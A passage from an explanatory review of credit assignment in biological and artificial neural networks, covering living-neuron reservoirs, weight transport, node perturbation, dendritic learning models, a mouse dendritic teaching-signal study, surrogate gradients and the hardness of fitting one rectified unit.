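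Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between living and artificial reservoirs in *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*. They stimulated cultured mouse neurons with patterns of electrodes and compared them with 4,096 artificial units that received similar noise. The living neurons were more accurate at telling four single points apart (98% against 82%), slightly less accurate on bars at four angles (92% against 98%), and about equally accurate on ten digits shaped like those on a digital clock (around 71%). The researchers think the artificial network did badly on single points because the noise fell directly on the few inputs that mattered.

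The living network's circulating activity did not seem to help with the clock digits. Accuracy was highest when the readout used only the first 5 ms after stimulation, about the time a signal takes to cross one synapse, and fell as later activity was included. The neurons separated from the electrodes by the fewest synapses therefore carried the most useful information.

Living neurons also pose a generalisation problem that artificial reservoirs don't, because the network itself changes. A readout trained on the first day's responses to the clock digits scored 46% on the second day and 37% on the third. When Ciampi and colleagues trained a new readout each day, accuracy stayed around 70%, so the cultures still carried the information but in a different form. *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026) proposes measuring each culture's spontaneous activity, then stabilising it, before training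 the readout.

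## Why is learning such models still an unsolved problem?

Nobody yet knows how to train networks of realistic neurons as well as ordinary deep networks. Backpropagation needs information that a neuron doesn't seem to have, and it also needs a slope, which a spike doesn't provide. No finding about single units has led to a training rule that reliably improves generalisation.

### The error signal in backpropagation

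Credit assignment means working out how each unit or connection should change so that the whole network performs better. Backpropagation does this by calculating how the loss would respond to a small change in each unit's input. Suppose that hidden unit $j$ has a total input $z_j$ and an activity $\phi(z_j)$, and that it connects to each unit $k$ in the next layer with a weight $w_{kj}$. If its input rises by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, then:

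1. Its activity changes by $\phi'(z_j)\,\varepsilon$, where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$.
2. The input to each later unit $k$ changes by $w_{kj}\,\phi'(z_j)\,\varepsilon$.
3. The loss changes by $\delta_k$ times that amount, where $\delta_k$ is the rate at which the loss changes with unit $k$'s input.

Adding up the effects through all the later units and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the error signal for unit $j$:

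$$\delta_j=\phi'(z_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

The calculation starts at the output, where the error is known, and works backwards one layer at a time. Each incoming weight then changes by $-\eta\,\delta_j x_i$, where $x_i$ is the activity arriving through that connection and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The difficulty for a neuron is the weights $w_{kj}$. Suppose that a unit has a slope of 1 and connects to two later units with error signals of 0.4 and 0.3. Its weight to the first is 0.5:

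| Weight to the second unit | Error signal | Change that lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.4 | more activity |
| −0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05 | less activity |

How a neuron should change one of its synapses depends on the strength of a synapse on another cell, which the neuron has no known way to measure. This is the weight transport problem. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) points out that early visual areas would need precise information about billions of synapses in later areas.

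Backpropagation is unrealistic in other ways too. It sends errors back through the same weights that carried activity forward, whereas synapses generally work in one direction (Etter, 2025, *The brain as a blueprint*). It also has one phase for processing the input and another for sending errors back, while neurons send and receive both kinds of signal all the time. Training can turn a positive weight into a negative one, but a synapse can't switch from exciting a neuron to inhibiting it.

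### One signal for every unit

Brains do have signals that reach many neurons at once, such as the release of dopamine after a reward. A network can learn from a single signal like this through node perturbation, in which every unit adds a small random amount $\xi_j$ to its input and the network measures how the loss changes. The weights then change according to a rule given in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024):

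$$\Delta w_{ji}=-\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,(L'-L)\,\xi_j\,x_i$$

The rule replaces backpropagation's error signal $\delta_j$ with the estimate $(L'-L)\,\xi_j/\sigma^2$, where $L$ is the loss without the noise, $L'$ is the loss with it, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise. This estimate can be computed without knowing other neurons' synapses.

The estimate is right on average, but very noisy. Suppose that units A and B have true error signals of −0.4 and 0.3, and that each adds either 0.1 or −0.1 to its input:

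| Noise in A | Noise in B | Change in loss | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.07 | −0.7 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.07 | −0.7 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.01 | −0.1 |

The four estimates average −0.4, but each is off by 0.3, the size of B's error signal, because it mixes A's effect on the loss with B's. With more units, the variance of A's estimate is the sum of all the other units' squared error signals. If $N$ units have error signals of equal size, averaging over $T$ trials leaves an error of about $\sqrt{(N-1)/T}$ times the true signal. The error is as large as the signal after about 1,000 trials with 1,000 units, or a million trials with a million units. Reducing it to a tenth of the signal takes 100 times as many trials.

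Perturbing a network's weights usually works worse than perturbing its units (node perturbation), because it has far more weights than units. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) explains that the variance of node perturbation grows with the number of cells, not the number of synapses. For 128 fully connected recurrent units, node perturbation has 128 sources of noise instead of 16,384.

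A unit that has no effect on the loss adds no noise to the other units' estimates, so a big network may learn an easy task faster than expected for its size. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites work by Züge and colleagues showing that weight perturbation can match or beat node perturbation, depending on how long the trials last and how many dimensions the task really has.

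Learning from a single signal is slow in practice. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites a finding that node perturbation needs 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, depending on the network's depth and width. The paper proposes making the units' activities less correlated so that their effects are easier to tell apart.

### Separate dendrites for feedback

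A better solution would give each neuron its own error signal without weight transport. One approach, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. During training, the forward weights adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. According to Etter, another approach copies only the sign of each forward weight, and in some cases comes close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

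Both approaches need to keep the error signal separate from the input. Guerguiev and colleagues suggested that neurons might do this with their dendrites. In the pyramidal neurons of the cortex, sensory input arrives mostly on basal dendrites near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives on apical dendrites far from it. They built a network for MNIST digits with 784 input units, 500 hidden units and ten output units, and gave each hidden unit separate basal and apical compartments. For each training image, it learns as follows:

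1. The image drives the hidden units through their basal compartments. The output units send feedback to the apical compartments through fixed random weights.
2. After roughly 50 to 60 ms of simulated time, each hidden unit converts its average apical voltage into a single number, $\alpha^f$. This imitates a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage in a real dendrite.
3. A teaching current makes the correct output unit fire at its maximum rate and silences the others. The feedback changes, and each hidden unit calculates a second number, $\alpha^t$.
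4. Each hidden unit adjusts its incoming weights to move its activity towards a target, which is its activity in the first phase plus $\alpha^t-\alpha^f$.

If a unit's activity is 0.30 and its apical signal rises from 0.40 to 0.55, its target is 0.45. This calculation uses only the unit's own activity and apical signals.

Guerguiev and colleagues trained the networks on 60,000 images for 60 passes and tested them on 10,000 new ones:

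| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 8.3% |
| One hidden layer, random feedback weights | 4.1% |
| One hidden layer, 80% of the feedback weights set to zero and the rest strengthened | 3.7% |
| One hidden layer, feedback weights equal to the forward weights | 3.6% |
| Two hidden layers, random feedback weights | 3.2% |

Hidden layers reduced the error, so the network was assigning credit to units that did not receive the correct answer directly. Ordinary networks of this size trained with backpropagation usually get about 2% wrong, so the remaining gap is small on this easy task. But adding more than two hidden layers did not significantly reduce the error further, and modern networks often have dozens.

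The researchers also measured the angle between their updates to the hidden weights and those backpropagation would have made. The angle started at almost exactly 90°, as it would for any two unrelated updates in a network with this many weights. It fell to about 65° during training, then rose to about 70°, where a small step lowers the loss about a third as much as a backpropagation step of the same size. When the feedback consisted of exact firing rates instead of spikes, the angle fell to about 35° before rising to 40°, where a step is about three-quarters as effective as backpropagation's. Much of the updates' inaccuracy therefore came from communicating with spikes.

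The two kinds of input had to stay mostly separate for the model to learn well. Learning was barely impaired when the apical compartment had a weak influence on the cell body, with a twelfth of the basal compartment's conductance, but it became significantly worse when the two compartments had equal influence. The model also needs a teaching current at the right moment, and nobody knows whether the brain has anything like one.

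### Cancelling the expected feedback

Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, tried to remove more of the unrealistic features. Their network has separate excitatory and inhibitory units, and it continues to send activity in both directions while it learns. Each of its two hidden layers has 500 excitatory units, 50 inhibitory units that act on the cell bodies and 50 that act on the dendrites. Their method, dendritic target propagation, works like this:

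1. The network processes an image. Excitatory units send activity to the dendrites in the layer below, and inhibitory units learn to cancel it, so that the dendrites stay close to zero.
2. A supervisory signal nudges each output unit towards its correct activity.
3. The resulting change in activity reaches the dendrites in the layer below. The inhibitory units have learned to cancel only the usual feedback, so the change is left over.
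4. What is left in a unit's dendrite determines how its incoming weights change. It also nudges the unit's own activity, which passes the signal down to the next layer.

Suppose that an output unit has an activity of 0.8 and sends feedback to a dendrite through a weight of 0.5. It adds 0.4, and inhibition subtracts 0.4. If the nudge raises the output unit's activity to 1.0, the feedback rises to 0.5 and leaves 0.1 in the dendrite, which is the feedback weight times the nudge. The incoming weights then change by

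$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,\hat d_i\,g_i\,a_j$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the signal left in the dendrite, $a_j$ is the activity of the unit sending the input, and $g_i$ is the unit's slope. This has the same form as backpropagation, with a slope multiplied by a weighted sum of later errors. The sign is reversed because a nudge points towards the target, whereas an error signal points away from it.

The network learned to classify digits accurately after seeing each training image at most once. Galloni and colleagues also tested it on points from interlocking spirals, which no straight line can separate, and the network did about as well as one trained with backpropagation. When the connections onto the dendrite-targeting inhibitory units stayed at their random starting values, they did not cancel the feedback properly and the network classified digits poorly.

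The main results depended on feedback weights that copied the forward weights, so they did not solve the weight transport problem. With fixed random feedback, the forward and feedback weights became less alike during training, contrary to what feedback alignment would predict. Galloni and colleagues then found a rule by which each feedback synapse learns from the activity of the two cells it connects, and it made the two sets of weights more alike than fixed random feedback did.

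They also compared 30,000 combinations of settings for each type of network, using separate images for this search and the final test so that the test remained fair. But the search is a form of learning outside the network, and a brain would have to get suitable settings from evolution or development.

*Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer theory in which feedback controls changes at synapses through bursts of spikes. Simulated networks based on the theory learned complex image recognition and reward tasks. The theory predicts that inhibitory neurons limit how many independent error signals the feedback can carry, which experimenters could test by comparing cortical areas with different densities of these neurons.

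### A test in mice

All these proposals require different neurons to receive different teaching signals. Such signals are hard to look for in the brain because researchers rarely know whether a particular neuron should become more or less active to improve the animal's performance. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by deciding themselves which neurons should become more active and which should become less active.

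Researchers chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each of six mice and randomly divided each mouse's chosen neurons into two equal groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. A mouse received sugar water if the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds. Over two weeks the mice became faster and more accurate, mainly by reducing the activity of the neurons that turned the pattern away.

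To look for teaching signals, the researchers recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and in its distant apical dendrite. The two sites usually became active together, so the researchers fitted a line to predict the size of the dendrite's response from the size of the response near the cell body. They then checked whether each dendritic response was larger or smaller than predicted.

If every neuron received the same signal, both groups' dendrites should have responded in the same way as the pattern moved towards the target. If the signals were specific to each neuron's role, the groups should have differed:

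| | Dendrites of "towards" neurons as the error falls | Dendrites of "away" neurons as the error falls |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal for all | stronger | stronger |
| Signals specific to each role | stronger | weaker |
| Result | stronger | weaker |

The opposite responses appeared in all six mice. They also appeared when the researchers compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active while the error rose and fell. Without this control, activity in the "towards" group could have produced a similar pattern because it reduces the error by design.

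The dendritic signals also contained a little information about the result of each trial. A classifier using signals from the two seconds before a trial ended predicted success or failure with an average accuracy of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 63% with signals from the two seconds after the mouse reached the target or the trial failed.

To test whether learning required these signals, the researchers took another set of mice and used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on apical dendrites. This removed the difference between the two groups of neurons and disrupted learning. It is the strongest evidence that the signals matter, but the inhibition also made the recorded neurons active less often. Learning might have suffered because of this reduced activity rather than the loss of the neurons' specific teaching signals.

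Francioni and colleagues note that the dendritic signals they found followed changes in the error, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. They say the results could also fit target propagation, in which feedback carries a desired activity for each neuron. It isn't clear whether the signals change synapses, because they might only help control the neurons' activity from moment to moment. The experiment also didn't test whether errors pass from one layer or brain area to another, which is the hard part of credit assignment in a deep network.

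The signals may also be less specific than "neuron-specific" suggests. Nearby neurons that did not control the pattern showed the same opposite responses in their dendrites if their activity was correlated with one of the two groups. Feedback to whole groups of related neurons could produce this result. It would still be much more useful than a single signal shared by all neurons, but less precise than backpropagation.

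According to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and senior researcher Mark Harnett calls it the first biological evidence of this kind of learning in the cortex. The mice always practised with the same neurons and the same target, so the study doesn't show whether specific teaching signals help an animal generalise.

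### Spikes have no useful slope

Even with perfect feedback, backpropagation can't train spiking units directly. A spiking unit outputs 1 if its state $U$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. A small change in $U$ usually doesn't change the output, so the slope $\phi'$ is zero except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Since the error signal is a multiple of the slope, it is zero for nearly every unit, and the weights don't change.

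The standard solution is a surrogate gradient. The network still produces ordinary spikes, but the backward calculation uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the true one. A common choice is

$$\phi'(U)\approx\frac{1}{(1+\beta|U-\theta|)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold and $\beta$ sets how quickly the slope falls away on either side of it. With a threshold of 1 and a $\beta$ of 10, the slopes are:

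| State $U$ | Spike? | True slope | Surrogate slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | no | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1.10 | yes | 0 | 0.25 |

If a spike would lower the loss, a unit at 0.90 now receives a signal to increase its input. After several updates it may cross the threshold and fire. Surrogate gradients have made it practical to train spiking networks on tasks such as speech recognition, as Perez-Nieves's and Bouanane's groups did.

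But a surrogate gradient isn't the gradient of the network's actual loss. Moving a unit from 0.90 to 0.95 doesn't change the output, although the surrogate predicts an improvement. Following these slopes isn't guaranteed in general to produce a good network, and the result can depend on the curve. A $\beta$ of 100 gives a curve more like a real threshold, but the slope at 0.90 falls to 0.008, so the unit hardly learns. Depth makes this worse because the slopes multiply across layers. Five layers with slopes of 0.25 reduce an error signal to about a thousandth of its size, unless the weights compensate.

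Surrogate gradients also don't solve the credit assignment problem. The calculation still sends errors backwards through the forward weights and, for sounds, backwards through time as well. A one-second recording in steps of 0.5 ms has 2,000 steps, so a network of 128 units has to store 256,000 states before its weight changes can be calculated. A computer can do this, but neurons have no known way to replay their exact history in reverse.

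### Even one unit can be hard to fit

Having a slope doesn't guarantee that training will find the best weights, even for a single standard unit, also called a rectified unit because it replaces negative sums with zero. Finding the weights that give the lowest squared error on a set of examples can be extremely difficult if the examples can have any inputs and labels.

One way to see why is to turn another hard problem into this one. Suppose you want to choose the largest possible committee from Ann, Ben and Cara, but Ann won't serve with either of the others. Give the unit one input per person and these training examples:

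| Input (Ann, Ben, Cara) | Label | Output with weights −1, 1, 1 | Output with weights 1, −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total squared error | | 1 | 2 |

A positive weight means that a person is on the committee. Each example with one person favours a positive weight for that person. In each example with two people, who are a conflicting pair, the two weights have to add up to zero or less, so at most one can be positive. The best weights are therefore positive only for Ben and Cara, and the error of 1 is the number of people left out.

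The same construction works for any number of people and conflicts. With $n$ people, repeating each conflict example more than $4n^3$ times ensures that breaking a rule never lowers the total error. The lowest possible error, rounded up to a whole number, is then the number of people left out of the largest committee. A fast method for fitting one unit would therefore solve every committee problem quickly. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a power of $n$ unless P = NP, which most experts doubt.

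Pasin Manurangsi and Daniel Reichman proved in 2018 that even finding approximately the best weights for one rectified unit is NP-hard. The best weights here are those that give the lowest squared error on the training examples. The result applies when the weights can take any value, the number of inputs isn't fixed in advance, and the inputs and labels are unrestricted.

Learning is difficult when the unit can't fit every label. If some set of weights does fit them all, standard methods can find it efficiently, because each positive label gives an equation for the weighted sum and each zero label requires the sum to be zero or less. Otherwise, the unit has to fit some examples poorly. Once it outputs zero for an example, its slope there is also zero, so you can't tell from the gradient for that example whether fitting different examples poorly would have been better.

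Training can succeed even when the problem is hard in the worst case. The Inception network, for example, had enough units to fit 50,000 random labels perfectly. The hardness result also concerns only training error, and a perfect fit would not show how well the network performs on new data. The result shows that no efficient learning rule can guarantee the best fit for every dataset, however realistic the network's units are. Any guarantee needs assumptions about the data, such as limits on the noise or on how the inputs are distributed.

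### From a finding to a training rule

The experiments on single units suggest that training could reward a property found in the units of good networks. This works only if the property improves generalisation, and a network can often acquire the property without generalising better.

A training rule that rewarded robustness to ablation could succeed by making copies of units, without improving generalisation. If we replace each hidden unit in a trained network with ten copies, and give each copy a tenth of the original's outgoing weights, the new network gives the same output for every input, so its test accuracy is unchanged. But silencing one unit now removes only a tenth as much from the next layer's input.

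A more general obstacle is that two networks can give identical measurements on the training data but generalise differently. Suppose that every training input is a number between 0 and 1, and a network contains a rectified unit with an activity of $\max(0, x-1)$. The unit is silent throughout training, so its selectivity can't be measured and silencing it has no effect. Every measurement of activity or ablation on the training data would be the same whether its outgoing weight was 0 or 10, but for a new input of 2, the network's output would differ by 10. A rule based only on such measurements can't distinguish the two networks without a further assumption about which solutions are likely to be right, such as the assumption behind weight decay that solutions with small weights are better.

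Attempts to turn findings into rules for training networks have had mixed results. Penalising class selectivity helped one image network but slightly harmed another, and training only the supposed super weights of OLMo-1B destroyed its ability to answer questions. Perhaps the most successful attempt of the past two years came in 2025, when Ghosal and colleagues built a shared pool of memorisation units into language models. This reduced memorisation but did not improve generalisation.

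Liu and Lu's frequency filter improved generalisation, but it relied on knowing the rule in advance. A general training method would have to work without that knowledge. To be convincing, it would have to beat well-tuned weight decay and dropout on several kinds of task, with its settings fixed before the final tests.

### Does the brain need backpropagation?

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain needs anything like backpropagation. Marblestone and colleagues describe theories in which each area of the cortex organises itself, using rules that depend only on the activity of the two neurons at a synapse. In Hebbian learning, the best-known rule of this type, a connection strengthens when the two neurons it joins are active together. Some versions find the main patterns of variation in the input without any error signal. The brain could also train only the last step of a calculation, as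 researchers do when they train a readout attached to living neurons.

Marblestone and colleagues think that self-organising mechanisms are probably not enough to explain how well brains learn. Galloni and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained the hidden layers of one network with a Hebbian rule and used errors only at the output. The hidden units became highly selective but did not learn the features that the task required. The images they preferred looked much like the average of a whole class, some units responded to several digits, and the network classified digits poorly. However, this experiment tested only one Hebbian rule on one task, so other forms of self-organisation might do better.

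Brains may also have less to learn than an artificial network that starts with random weights. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that evolution supplies a useful structure and goals that change as an animal develops. For example, a duckling first learns to recognise its parent, then uses that knowledge to learn other skills. If earlier stages make later ones easier, a brain could need less precise credit assignment than a network that learns everything from labels.

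The brain could also learn from errors without closely matching backpropagation. Galloni and colleagues tested a rule based on a kind of plasticity found in the hippocampus, which links inputs and dendritic signals that occur up to several seconds apart. The rule sometimes strengthened connections that backpropagation would have weakened. Even so, the network classified digits about as well as it did with a rule designed to approximate backpropagation.

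An exact match with backpropagation might not even be desirable. Networks trained with it tend to forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones, and Galloni and colleagues note that any algorithm that copied it precisely would have the same problem. They also say that researchers still do not know how brains learn from so few examples. Finding backpropagation's error signals in neurons would not explain this, because artificial networks already use those signals and usually need far more examples.
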